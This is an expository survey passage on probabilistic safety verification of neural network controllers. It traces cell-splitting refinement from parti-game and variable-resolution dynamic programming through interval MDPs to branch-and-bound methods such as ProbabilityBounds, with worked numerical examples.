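# Refining probabilistic safety verification of neural networks region by region

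## Bounding the probability of failure over a whole region

Probabilistic safety verification of neural networks is a branch of formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically. It aims to prove a limit on how often a system containing a neural network can fail. The typical system is a controller. At each moment, the machine it controls is in some state, which for an aircraft might be its altitude, its climb rate and the position of another aircraft nearby. The set of all possible states is the state space, which has infinitely many points because these quantities vary continuously. A policy is a function that picks an action in each state, and in a neural network controller that function is a trained network. The states that count as failures, such as a collision, make up the failure set.

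Engineers can get a good estimate of such a system's failure rate by simulating it many times, but simulation covers only the points they try. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) give this as their reason for wanting proofs in aircraft collision avoidance in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. A verifier takes one region at a time, usually a box called a cell, and proves something about every point in it at once. A probabilistic certificate is a proved bound on the probability of failure that holds for every point of a region, or for a stated distribution of inputs. The first bound a verifier produces is often "at most 1", which is useless because it is true of every probability.

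### Two different probabilities

One question is how likely a single run of the network is to produce an unsafe output. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, bound this probability when the input follows a known distribution. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, consider inputs disturbed by Gaussian noise. In both cases, the answer is one number for the whole distribution.

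The other kind concerns a system that acts repeatedly. The network picks an action, the system moves to a new state, and the network picks again. The question is how likely the system is to enter the failure set, either ever or within some number of steps. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study controllers with hardware faults, where an action may, with some probability, fail to execute or "stick" and execute twice. Each starting state has its own failure probability, and they look for the largest one over a region of starting states.

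So the first question is about an average and the second is about a worst case. A certificate that bounds the average can hold even if the network fails on every input in a small set, provided those inputs are improbable enough. The same average error rate can also have different consequences over time. A network that errs on one input in a thousand may be harmless if its next decision corrects the error, or lethal if the errors occur in states that the system keeps returning to.

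### What a verifier can prove about one cell

Answering both questions relies on a network verifier, which takes a network, a cell and a requirement on the network's outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) lists the possible results as "holds", "violated" and "unknown".

The simplest way to get an answer is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the network with a range. The low end of a weighted sum is computed from the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. The high end is computed the opposite way. Networks also commonly use the ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Its output never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the two ends of the output range.

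*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) has an example small enough to work by hand. The inputs are the distance x to an intruder and its angle of approach y. One hidden unit computes 2x + 3y and the other computes x + y, each followed by a ReLU. The output is the first minus the second, a steering angle that must not exceed 20. Let x lie in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. The first unit then ranges from 11 to 27 and the second from 5 to 11. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The bounds on the output are therefore 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22. Since 22 is over the limit, the verifier has to return "unknown".

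Now take a smaller cell, with the same x but y only in [1, 3]. The units range over [11, 21] and [5, 9], the output over [2, 16], and the requirement holds at every point of the cell. (The other half, with y in [3, 5], gives [6, 20], so cutting the original cell in two settles it.)

The requirement was already true on the large cell, where the output is just x + 2y and ranges from 6 to 16. An output of 22 would need the first unit to be 27, which happens only at x = 6 and y = 5, and the second unit to be 5, which happens only at x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it tracks only the ends of each range and ignores the fact that both units depend on the same inputs. Wang and colleagues also describe a method that tracks formulas instead of numbers, and here it recovers [6, 16] exactly. Larger networks are harder to bound. When a ReLU's input range straddles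 zero, intervals also lose the relation between its input and output, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that the bounds on deep networks often become vacuous.

This sort of analysis over-approximates the system's behaviour, which means it includes everything the system can do and possibly some things it cannot. If the over-approximation stays within the limit, so does the real system, but if it exceeds the limit, the bound is inconclusive.

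A cell can also be inconclusive because it contains both safe and unsafe inputs, and better arithmetic cannot fix this. Suppose the limit were 10. The point x = 4, y = 1 gives 6 and the point x = 6, y = 5 gives 16, so one is safe and the other is not. A verifier can correctly answer "violated", but computing a probability requires knowing how much of the cell is unsafe, and the only way to find out is to split it into smaller cells.

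Boetius and colleagues call a verification method sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples genuine, and complete if it finds a proof or a counterexample for every network in finite time. Interval arithmetic on one cell is sound but incomplete. Liu and colleagues apply soundness only to the answer "holds", so a method still counts as sound if it reports "violated" merely because its over-approximation crossed the limit. Such a false report is harmless in a plain safety proof, but it would cause an error when adding up the probability of unsafe inputs.

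### Adding up the cells

When the input distribution is known, it is simple to turn the verifier's verdicts into bounds on the probability of failure. The inputs are divided into cells that do not overlap, and the verifier runs on each one. The total probability of the unsafe cells is a lower bound, and one minus the total probability of the safe cells is an upper bound. Li and colleagues compute these totals for Gaussian inputs, where the probability of a box is a product with one factor per dimension (after a change of coordinates, if the inputs are correlated).

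If the small network's limit is lowered to 16 and its inputs are uniform over the original cell, analysing the whole cell gives an output range of [0, 22] and no verdict, so the failure probability is between 0 and 1. Splitting the cell in two shows that the lower half is safe, with range [2, 16], but leaves the upper half undecided, with range [6, 20], so the failure probability is at most 0.5. The true failure probability is 0, because x + 2y never exceeds 16 on this cell. The upper bound counts every undecided cell in full as a possible failure, and the gap between the two bounds equals the total probability of the undecided cells.

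Boetius and colleagues point out that computing the probability exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Good bounds on particular networks may still be possible, and the methods aim for these.

### Certain bounds and 99% bounds

Drawing inputs at random and counting failures gives an estimate of the failure probability with much less computation. If 459 independent draws produce no failure, we can say with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%, because a network with a failure probability of 1% or more would pass all 459 draws less than 1% of the time. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of its inputs.

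The confidence level applies to the procedure as a whole, not to any single bound. Someone who certifies many networks this way should expect up to one false bound in a hundred among networks that do fail that often, and could not tell which bounds were false. The bounds from cells carry no such risk. Boetius and colleagues call the algorithms that give these bounds "sound" and the other kind "probably sound". They consider sound algorithms preferable in critical applications such as medicine and flight, but acknowledge that probably sound ones gain efficiency by giving up soundness.

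Bounds described as certain also depend on how the proof models arithmetic. Most proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that interval arithmetic with outward rounding bounds the exact value. Interval arithmetic also bounds the output of the deployed network if the order of operations is fixed and the analysis follows it. If the order can vary from run to run, analysing one arbitrarily chosen order may not be enough to bound that output.

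### Failure over many steps

The standard model for a system that keeps acting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, a known probability of each next state. Once a policy has fixed the action in every state, what remains is a chain of states with known probabilities. Write Pₖ(s) for the probability of reaching the failure set within k steps from state s, and T(s, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′. Then:

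- Pₖ(s) = 1 if s is in the failure set;
- P₀(s) = 0 if it is not;
- otherwise Pₖ(s) = Σ T(s, s′) · Pₖ₋₁(s′), with the sum running over all next states s′.

In words, the value is 1 inside the set, and elsewhere it is the probability-weighted average of the next states' values. Katz and colleagues use the example of a slippery square with a pit in the middle. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. Suppose the intended move leads to a state with failure probability 0.03, and the slips lead to states with failure probabilities 0.13, 0.12 and 0. The current state's failure probability is then 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.1 × (0.13 + 0.12 + 0) = 0.046.

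With no limit on the number of steps, a program repeats the update until the values stop changing. Values that start from zero rise towards the true probability from below, so a program that stops early understates the risk. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) recounts that until about a decade ago, popular tools used this method with no sound rule for when to stop. To fix this, a program can run a second sequence that starts above the true probability and decreases, and stop when the two sequences nearly meet.

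A continuous state space has too many states to handle one by one, so the verifier treats each cell as a single state. This makes the result less precise in two ways. First, the network may pick different actions at different points of a cell, so Katz and colleagues use a network verifier to list the actions that can occur and then assume the worst one. Second, points in the same cell may land in different cells, so they assume the worst landing cell for each outcome. Any cell that touches the failure set gets the value 1. Each assumption can only raise the result, so it is an upper bound for every point of the cell. In the slippery square, suppose the intended move could land in either of two cells, with bounds 0.03 and 0.13. The verifier then assigns the move's full probability of 0.7 to the second cell, which raises the bound from 0.046 to 0.116.

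When transition probabilities vary within a cell, an interval MDP can give a lower and upper bound for each one. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) introduced the model in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, partly to represent many states as one, and Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended it to the probability of reaching a set of states. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, need it because their policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that differ from state to state. They prove that the highest failure probability in the interval model is an upper bound on the real system's failure probability.

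Finding that highest value adds one step to each update. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives a short procedure for it. For example, a cell might have three successors with failure bounds 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and transition probabilities in [0.1, 0.4], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5]. The procedure first gives each successor its minimum probability, which uses up 0.6. It then adds the remaining 0.4 to the most dangerous successor until that reaches its maximum, and moves on to the next. The resulting probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the failure bound is 0.41. Starting with the safest successor instead would give 0.20.

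The intervals can come from an over-approximation of the system or from samples of its behaviour, and *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a way to construct each kind. If the intervals come from samples, the final bound holds only with some confidence, even if the rest of the computation is exact. In both cases the bound applies to the model, so the certificate does not cover real pilots who respond differently from the modelled ones.

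### How a safe system gets a bound of 1

Each step adds another worst-case assumption, and the errors compound. In one test by Katz and colleagues, the bound on the probability of collision was still 1.0 after they had divided the state space into about 340,000 cells. Bacci and Parker likewise report that naive versions of their interval model give bounds too high to be useful.

A simple example is a robot that moves along a line and fails if it backs over an edge at position 0. Each step takes it half a metre forward with probability 0.9 and half a metre back with probability 0.1. If it starts anywhere between one and two metres from the edge, it must take at least three more steps back than forward to fall, so the probability that it ever falls is at most (1/9)³, or 1 in 729.

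With cells one metre wide, a forward step from the cell between one and two metres may end in the same cell or the next one out, and the worst case is the same cell. A backward step may end in the same cell or the one nearer the edge, and the worst case is the nearer one. In the abstract model, the robot stays in its cell with probability 0.9, moves towards the edge with probability 0.1, and never moves away from it, so it eventually falls. The bound is therefore 1 for every cell, including one a hundred metres from the edge. With cells half a metre wide, each step carries one cell exactly onto another, and the same computation gives a bound of 1 in 729.

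## 1991 to 2015: Splitting cells in reinforcement learning and in models of random systems

The robot on the line got a useful bound once its cells were half as wide. Halving every cell is the obvious cure for a loose bound, and on a line it costs only twice as many cells. With d state variables it costs 2ᵈ times as many, which is 16 times for four variables and 512 times for nine. The size of the whole grid grows like this:

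| State variables | 2 cells per variable | 10 cells per variable | 100 cells per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 9 | 512 | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ |

This growth is called the curse of dimensionality, and researchers met it in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error, long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. Much of the early work used "grid worlds" with a small number of squares, and the natural way to move on to a robot arm was to lay a grid over its state space too. Moore (1991), in *Variable Resolution Dynamic Programming*, looked for a way to plan in spaces with several continuous variables, where a plain grid gets too big. Moore and Atkeson (1995), in *The Parti-game Algorithm for Variable Resolution Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional State-spaces*, mention an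 earlier example of dividing a space unevenly, a 1982 system for controlling the force a robot applies. They also point out a drawback of the 1991 method, which needed a guess at a workable path before it could start.

### The parti-game algorithm

Parti-game, their replacement, learns to steer a system to a goal region without prior information about how the system moves or where the obstacles are. It assumes that the system is deterministic, its paths are continuous and the goal's location is known. It searches for any route that works rather than the best one.

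Moore and Atkeson give the example of a maze of six square cells in two rows of three, with the goal at the top right and a barrier near the bottom right. In each cell, the planner chooses only which neighbouring cell to aim for. A simple controller then steers the robot towards that neighbour's centre until the robot leaves its cell or gets stuck. If the planner assumes the robot starts at the centre of each cell, it sends the robot from the bottom middle cell to the bottom right one, and from there up to the goal. Both moves work from the centres, but the robot actually enters the bottom right cell on the wrong side of the barrier and can't go up from there.

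Averaging over the positions in a cell doesn't help. The robot reaches the bottom right cell from 65% of the positions in the bottom middle cell, and it reaches the goal from 91% of the positions in the bottom right cell. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the route takes 1/0.65 + 1/0.91 = 2.64 moves on average, which looks better than the safe route of four moves round the other side. This calculation is only valid if a robot that fails starts its next attempt from a new random position in the cell, but it is still jammed against the barrier in the same spot.

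So Moore and Atkeson let an imaginary adversary choose the robot's position within its cell before every move. Write J(i) for the number of moves from cell i to the goal in this game. Then J is 0 at the goal, and everywhere else

J(i) = 1 + minₖ maxⱼ J(j),

where k runs over the neighbours the robot can aim for and j over the cells where it might end up if it aims for k. A value of 4 means that the robot is certain to arrive within four moves. An infinite value means that the adversary can keep it from the goal forever, and Moore and Atkeson call such a cell a losing cell.

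This is the same worst-case assumption that Katz and colleagues make about landing cells, and it is just as pessimistic. A couple of small obstacles in a nearly empty maze can make the starting cell a losing one. Parti-game deals with this in two ways. First, it lets the adversary choose only among outcomes the robot has already experienced, and it assumes that any untried move will succeed. Second, when the robot is in a losing cell, the algorithm treats the cells as too coarse and splits some of them.

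The algorithm splits the losing cells that touch a non-losing cell, together with those non-losing neighbours, halving each along its longest side. If a route to the goal exists, it must leave the losing region somewhere, through a gap that the current cells are too coarse to show. Splitting the robot's own cell may be useless, because if all its neighbours are losing cells too, the pieces will still lead only to losing cells. Splitting on both sides of the border keeps very large cells from ending up next to tiny ones. The algorithm then discards the recorded moves that involve the old cells and solves the game again. It starts with two cells, the goal and everything else, and makes every later split in response to a failure.

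To find out how much the uneven splitting contributed, Moore and Atkeson also ran a version that split every cell whenever the robot landed in a losing one. An update is one recalculation of one cell's value.

| Task | Variables | Cells, uneven | Cells, uniform | Updates, uneven | Updates, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze | 2 | 119 | 1,024 | 20,682 | 198,032 |
| Puck on a hill | 2 | 14 | 256 | 353 | 123,520 |
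| Rod among obstacles | 3 | 149 | 8,192 | 129,981 | 13.1 million |
| Puck on a hilly surface | 4 | 20 | 256 | 2,466 | 137,996 |
| Snake robot with nine joints | 9 | 85 | out of memory | 22,236 | out of memory |

The snake robot had to curl up, rotate and uncurl to get past a barrier. Parti-game converged on a route after seven trials, using 85 cells, whereas a grid with only two cells per joint has 512. Moore and Atkeson also tried that grid, but the robot got stuck and the program eventually classified the task as impossible.

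Other comparisons favour parti-game less. On the two-dimensional maze, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, used a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Given the goal's location, it needed 13,526 updates, fewer than parti-game's 20,682. An ordinary path search with a map of the maze needed only 857. Parti-game's robot moved less, exploring for the equivalent of 954 steps, against 13,526 for Q-learning. A verifier works from a model and never moves a robot, so only parti-game's other advantage, its smaller number of cells, carries over to verification.

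In the example of the puck on the hill, the engine is too weak to push the puck straight up the slope, so the puck has to back away first to build up speed. On a plot of position against velocity, a curve separates the states where the puck is fast enough to get over the hill from those where it isn't. After the program had learned from 200 random starting points, the small cells were lined up along this curve, although the program had been given no information about escape velocity.

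A border like this has one dimension fewer than the space around it, which limits how much uneven cells can reduce the total number of cells. With four variables and 100 cells along each, a uniform grid has 100 million cells, and a flat border parallel to one side of the grid passes through a million of them. Uneven cells lower the exponent in the number of cells by roughly one, which weakens the curse of dimensionality but doesn't remove it.

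Moore and Atkeson knew that their rule of cutting a cell across its longest side was crude. If the robot has tried to go north from two places in a cell and succeeded from only one, a cut between those places is more useful. They also left open which cells are best to split.

### Splitting for an accurate value

Parti-game only distinguishes winning cells from losing ones. In many control problems, some successes are better than others, for example because they take less time or fuel. Each state then has a value, the total reward the system will collect from there if it acts as well as possible. Munos and Moore (1999), in *Variable resolution discretization for high-accuracy solutions of optimal control problems*, asked which cells a program should split to get close to the best policy. They considered only deterministic systems.

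Munos and Moore store their cells in a kd-tree. The root is the whole state space, each branching cuts a box in two along one variable, and the leaves are the current cells. Parti-game gave each cell a single number, but Munos and Moore keep values at the corners of the boxes and interpolate between them. A d-dimensional box has 2ᵈ corners, and interpolating from all of them takes a lot of computation when d is large, so they first cut each box into triangles (or the equivalent shape in more dimensions) by Kuhn triangulation. Each piece has only d + 1 corners, so interpolating at a point in a four-dimensional box takes 5 corner values instead of 16, and in a nine-dimensional box it takes 10 instead of 512.

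To update the value at a corner, a program finds where each available action leads, adds the interpolated value there to the reward collected on the way, and keeps the best total. The landing point usually lies between corners. If it lies three quarters of the way from corner C to corner B, its interpolated value is 0.75 · V(B) + 0.25 · V(C). This is also the average value for a system that jumps to B with probability 0.75 and to C with probability 0.25. So once the policy is fixed, the model behaves like a Markov chain whose randomness comes entirely from the coarseness of the cells, since the real system is deterministic.

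The simplest splitting criteria are local and use only features of the cell itself. Some use the values at its corners. A cell with corner values of 0 and 8 is a better candidate for splitting than one with 5.0 and 5.1, because the interpolated value can be much further off. Others use the policy. If the best action is to thrust left at one corner and right at another, the controller has to switch somewhere inside the cell, and smaller cells would locate the switch more precisely.

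Splitting cells where the value is steep and splitting them where the policy switches can both waste cells. The value may be steep in a region where the best action is the same everywhere, so computing it more accurately there won't change what the controller does. The errors in a cell where the policy switches may come from values computed elsewhere, and splitting that cell won't fix those values.

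For this reason Munos and Moore (1999), in *Influence and Variance of a Markov Chain*, introduced two measures that account for more than the individual cell. Influence is how much a change at one state affects the values at others. Adding a small reward at state j raises the value at state i by that reward times I(j | i). Variance is the spread of the total future reward around its average, which is the state's value.

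Both can be written as recursions. In the simplest case every move takes the same time. Let T(i, k) be the probability of moving from i to k, r(i) the reward at i, and γ a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Then:

- I(j | i) = [1 if i = j, otherwise 0] + γ · Σₖ T(i, k) · I(j | k);
- σ²(i) = e(i) + γ² · Σₖ T(i, k) · σ²(k), where e(i) = Σₖ T(i, k) · (r(i) + γ · V(k) − V(i))².

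The term e(i) is the variance that a single step from i adds, and the rest comes from later states. Both recursions have the same form as the one for the value, so the same repeated updates can solve them.

Suppose γ = 1 and there are no rewards until the end. Let V(B) = 8 and V(C) = 0, both with zero variance, and let corner A land three quarters of the way from C to B, as before. Then V(A) = 6, and its variance is 0.75 · (8 − 6)² + 0.25 · (0 − 6)² = 12. Let another corner, Z, land halfway between A and a corner D that also has value 6 and zero variance. Z averages two equal values, so comparing them gives no reason to split a cell. But the variance at Z is 0.5 · 12 = 6, and all of it comes from A. The influence of A on Z is 0.5, and the influence of C on Z is 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.125. To make the value at Z more reliable, the program should split the cell between B and C, where A's move lands,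 even though Z's move doesn't land there.

Munos and Moore combine the two measures into one criterion, which gives priority to influential cells whose values are still uncertain. They tested it on the "car on the hill", which has two variables and resembles the puck's problem, and on two problems with four variables, one about a space shuttle and one about aeroplanes that have to meet. In their wider comparison, they judged each criterion by how close to optimal it came for a given number of cells. This is a fairer test than accuracy alone, since almost any criterion becomes accurate with enough cells.

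Moore and Munos (2000), in *Rates of Convergence for Variable Resolution Schemes in Optimal Control*, write that their experiments showed the importance of uneven resolution. Existing theoretical results bounded the error on a uniform grid by its resolution, so they did not account for the benefit of putting small cells in the right places. The paper derives rates of convergence (how fast the error shrinks as the grid gets finer) for uneven grids too.

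### When merging states does no harm

Every cell treats infinitely many states as one, and sometimes this loses no accuracy. Suppose the states are divided into groups so that, for each action, any two states in a group earn the same reward and have the same total probability of moving into each group. Each group then behaves exactly like a single state, and a value computed for the group is correct for all its members. For a failure probability, the reward doesn't matter, but each group must lie entirely inside or entirely outside the failure set.

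For the robot on the line, only the half-metre cells gave a useful bound, because they meet this condition and the metre-wide cells do not.

Continuous systems rarely divide into groups of exactly equivalent states, but approximate equivalence allows small differences within a group. Suppose that replacing a state with a representative of its group misplaces at most a fraction ε of the probability at each step. Failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this changes the result by at most ε per step, or Nε over N steps. With ε = 0.002 and 10 steps, the computed failure probability is off by at most 0.02. With 1,000 steps, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

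### Gridding a random system with an error bound

Verification researchers turned error bounds of this kind into splitting rules. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2013), in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures*, study random systems whose next state has a known probability density that depends on the current state. They want to compute the probability that such a system stays inside a bounded safe set A for N steps. The failure probability is one minus this number.

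Their method cuts A into cells, picks a representative point in each and applies that point's transition probabilities to the whole cell. The result is an ordinary Markov chain, which existing software can analyse. The computed answer can be too high or too low, so they need to prove how large the error can be.

The proof assumes that if two current states are a distance r apart, their densities for the next state differ by at most h · r at every point of A. Adding this up over the safe set, whose length, area or volume is L(A), shows that the two states' probabilities of staying safe differ by at most K · r, with K = h · L(A). Replacing a state with its cell's representative therefore adds an error of at most K · δ per step, where δ is the diameter of the largest cell. Over N steps the error is at most N · K · δ.

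This uniform version came from earlier work. It is wasteful because the single most sensitive place in the safe set determines h, and with it the cell size, everywhere. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate replace h by a separate constant h(i, j) for each pair of a starting cell i and a landing cell j. Each starting cell then gets its own

Kᵢ = Σⱼ h(i, j) · L(Aⱼ),

and the error is at most the maximum over all cells of N · Kᵢ · δᵢ. The local version can be much tighter, because h(i, j) is close to zero when the system has almost no chance of getting from cell i to cell j in one step. And since the error bound is a maximum, the cell with the largest term is the one to split first.

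For example, a vehicle might have to stay on a 10-metre track for 10 steps. On the left half, strong gusts scatter its next position widely, and h is 0.01. On the right half, the gusts are weaker and h is 0.1. Weak disturbances are harder for this method because they concentrate the density in a narrow peak, and a small shift of a narrow peak changes the density a lot. The term N · Kᵢ is 10 · 0.01 · 10 = 1 on the left and 10 · 0.1 · 10 = 10 on the right.

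With one 5-metre cell on each side, the local errors are 5 and 50, both too large to be useful. The program repeatedly halves the right-hand cell and its pieces. After four rounds there are 16 pieces, each with an error of about 3.1, so the left-hand cell now has the largest error and the program halves it next. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 64 cells on the left and 512 on the right, a total of 576. Halving uniformly takes 1,024. If the finished chain gives a failure probability of 0.03, the true probability is at most 0.13.

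Even so, the first 71 cells of this process give no benefit, because the error only drops below 1 with the 72nd. The saving over the uniform grid is also less than half, because half of the track needs fine cells anyway. The saving would still be at most about half in a four-dimensional space if half its volume needed fine cells. Uneven cells are useful when only a small part of the space needs fine cells, as with the region around the puck's escape velocity.

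*StocHy* (2019) describes a software tool that can either use a uniform grid or repeatedly split the cells with the largest local error until the whole model is accurate enough.

The factor N makes the bound useless for systems that run indefinitely. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) makes the related objection that methods relying on a fine grid overlook qualitative features such as absorbing states, which a system never leaves once it enters them. Over an unlimited time, these can matter more than any small error in the probabilities. If a system is certain to reach an absorbing state eventually, its failure probability depends entirely on which one it reaches.

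### Keeping the whole range of probabilities

In 2015, Lahijanian and colleagues used interval models instead of representative points, according to the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021). They turned a random system into a Markov chain with interval probabilities, and a system that a controller can switch between modes into an interval MDP. The survey reports that the resulting model has a smaller one-step error than a chain with a single probability for each transition.

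For example, a cell might cover the positions from 0 to 1, where each step adds a normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 and any position below −1 is a failure. The probability of failing in one step is 0.159 from position 0 and 0.023 from position 1. Using the midpoint to represent the cell would assign 0.067 to every point in it. The interval model records [0.023, 0.159], which contains the failure probability of every point in the cell.

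If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.1, this cell is inconclusive. Cutting it in half gives [0.067, 0.159] for the lower half and [0.023, 0.067] for the upper half. The upper half meets the requirement and needs no more work. Cutting the lower half again gives [0.106, 0.159] for positions up to 0.25, all of which violate the requirement, and [0.067, 0.106] for positions from 0.25 to 0.5. Only this last cell is still undecided, because the probability crosses 0.1 at a position of about 0.28. However long the splitting continues, one small cell around that position will remain inconclusive.

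The ends of the interval were easy to find here because the risk falls steadily as the position increases, so its extremes are at the ends of the cell. In general, finding them requires solving an optimisation problem for each pair of cells. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* covers systems whose motion increases with some influences and decreases with others. For these systems, two corners of a box are enough to enclose everywhere its points can go before the noise is added.

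Each cell has a lower and an upper bound on its probability of failure over many steps, and refinement has to close the gap between them. A wide gap may come from the cell's own intervals or from loose bounds on a successor several steps away. In the second case, splitting the cell achieves little. Munos and Moore's influence measure addresses this problem, although they developed it for values, not bounds.

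### Unsound rules for sound bounds

Bounds remain valid if a program stops early, but an interpolated value may be above or below the true one. Suppose the failure probability is 0 at one corner and 1 at the next, with the jump a third of the way along. Interpolation gives the midpoint a failure probability of 0.5, although a system that starts there is certain to fail. Using more cells shrinks the region where this happens but never gives a safe upper bound. Parti-game has a similar limitation. Its worst-case game guarantees that the system reaches the goal if the planner has every possible outcome of every move, but the learning version has only the outcomes observed so far.

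Gridding with an error bound and interval models both give a valid bound at every stage, however early someone stops them.

The splitting rule, on the other hand, doesn't affect whether the bound is valid, because a worst-case analysis of each piece covers every point in that piece, however the cell is split. A bad rule only wastes computation. A verifier can therefore take its splitting rules from reinforcement learning without using the interpolation, as Katz and colleagues later did for neural network controllers.

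## 2017 to 2026: Splitting the inputs of a single network decision

Refinement is easiest for a network that makes a single decision. The input comes from a known distribution, and no later step depends on the network's output. Looseness in one cell therefore can't spread to others, so refinement doesn't need anything like Munos and Moore's influence measure. It only has to shrink the total probability of the undecided cells, which is the gap between the two bounds.

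### FairSquare and SpaceScanner

FairSquare, which Albarghouthi and colleagues published in 2017, was an early program of this kind, and it tested for discrimination rather than safety. A typical test requires a network's approval rate for the disadvantaged group to be at least some fraction, commonly 0.8, of its rate for the advantaged group. According to Boetius and colleagues, FairSquare divides the input space into boxes, adds up the probabilities of the settled ones, and refines the division with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The solver makes each refinement computationally intensive. The networks in FairSquare's own benchmark have two or three inputs and at most two hidden units, yet when Boetius and colleagues reran the benchmark, FairSquare failed to finish 4 of the 18 test cases within 15 minutes.

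Converse and colleagues followed in 2020 with SpaceScanner, which handles general questions about a network's outputs. It uses concolic execution, which runs a program on actual inputs and records the conditions that determined its path. Each set of conditions describes a polytope, a region whose flat sides can lie at any angle. Polytopes fit the behaviour of a ReLU network more closely than boxes do, but their probabilities are harder to compute.

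### The ProbabilityBounds algorithm

Boetius and colleagues went back to boxes and replaced the solver with rougher bounds that a computer can calculate for many cells at once. Their algorithm, ProbabilityBounds, encloses the probability that the output meets a requirement:

1. Start with a single cell, the whole input space, and the bounds 0 and 1.
2. Take a batch of undecided cells, choosing the ones with the largest probability.
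3. Bound the network's output on each of them.
4. If the output meets the requirement everywhere in a cell, add the cell's probability to the lower bound. If it meets the requirement nowhere in the cell, subtract the cell's probability from the upper bound. In both cases, the cell needs no more work.
5. Split the other cells in the batch and go back to step 2.

Suppose there is one input, uniform on [0, 1], the output is safe when the input is above 0.3, and the bounds in step 3 are exact. The whole interval contains safe and unsafe points, so the algorithm halves it. The upper half, [0.5, 1], is safe, so the probability of a safe output is between 0.5 and 1. The algorithm then halves [0, 0.5]. The piece [0, 0.25] is unsafe, which lowers the upper bound to 0.75. Halving [0.25, 0.5] shows that [0.375, 0.5] is safe, which raises the lower bound to 0.625.

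| Round | Undecided cell | Bounds on the probability of a safe output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | [0.25, 0.375] | 0.625 to 0.75 |

The true value is 0.7. Each round halves the gap because only the cell containing 0.3 stays undecided. After ten rounds, the gap is below 0.001. Three rounds would be enough to prove that at least 60% of outputs are safe.

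In practice, the bounds on the output are not exact. Boetius and colleagues use CROWN, a method that encloses the output between two linear functions of the inputs. This preserves information about how the output depends on the inputs, which interval arithmetic loses. For instance, if the input x of a ReLU ranges from −3 to 2, CROWN bounds the ReLU below by 0 and above by the line 0.4x + 1.2. The program solved all 18 FairSquare cases with CROWN but only 14 with interval arithmetic.

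CROWN can give a worse bound on a smaller cell. On the wider range, the lower bound was 0, but if x ranges only from −1 to 2, CROWN uses the line x as the lower line, which goes down to −1. Both bounds are true, but the looser one can delay settling a cell. The bounds on the probability still never get worse, because settled cells stay settled.

A fairness test involves several probabilities, and the program runs ProbabilityBounds on all of them in parallel. Let p be the probability that a random person is disadvantaged and approved, and q the probability that they are advantaged and approved. If the two groups are equally large, the ratio of their approval rates is p/q. Suppose p is in [0.18, 0.22] and q is in [0.20, 0.24]. The ratio could then be as low as 0.18/0.24 = 0.75, so it may or may not reach the required 0.8. More splitting might narrow the bounds to [0.19, 0.21] for p and [0.21,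 0.23] for q. The ratio would then be at least 0.19/0.23 ≈ 0.83, so the network would pass even though neither probability is known exactly.

The method needs a distribution for which the probability of a box is easy to compute. Inputs can be unbounded, as with a normal distribution. The program cuts such an input at 0, then cuts the positive side at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the remaining tail is so improbable that step 2 no longer selects it.

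### Choosing the dimension to cut

With more than one input, the program must also choose which side of the box to halve. The simplest rule, LongestEdge, picks the longest side, as parti-game did. Boetius and colleagues prefer BaBSB, which tries every dimension. It calculates the output bounds of both halves with interval arithmetic, which takes less computation than CROWN, and picks the dimension that brings some half closest to being settled. If an output of at least 0 meets the requirement, this is the dimension whose halves include the highest lower bound or the lowest upper bound.

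Let the output be 10x + y − 3, with x in [0, 1] and y in [0, 2]. LongestEdge cuts y in half, which gives output ranges of [−3, 8] and [−2, 9]. Both include negative and positive values, so both halves are undecided. BaBSB compares this with cutting x, which gives [−3, 4] and [2, 9]. The second range is entirely positive, so that half is safe. BaBSB therefore cuts x and settles half of the cell.

On the FairSquare benchmark, the program solved all 18 cases with BaBSB but only 8 with LongestEdge. LongestEdge was faster on four easy cases, where trying every dimension took more time than it saved.

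### When the bounds meet

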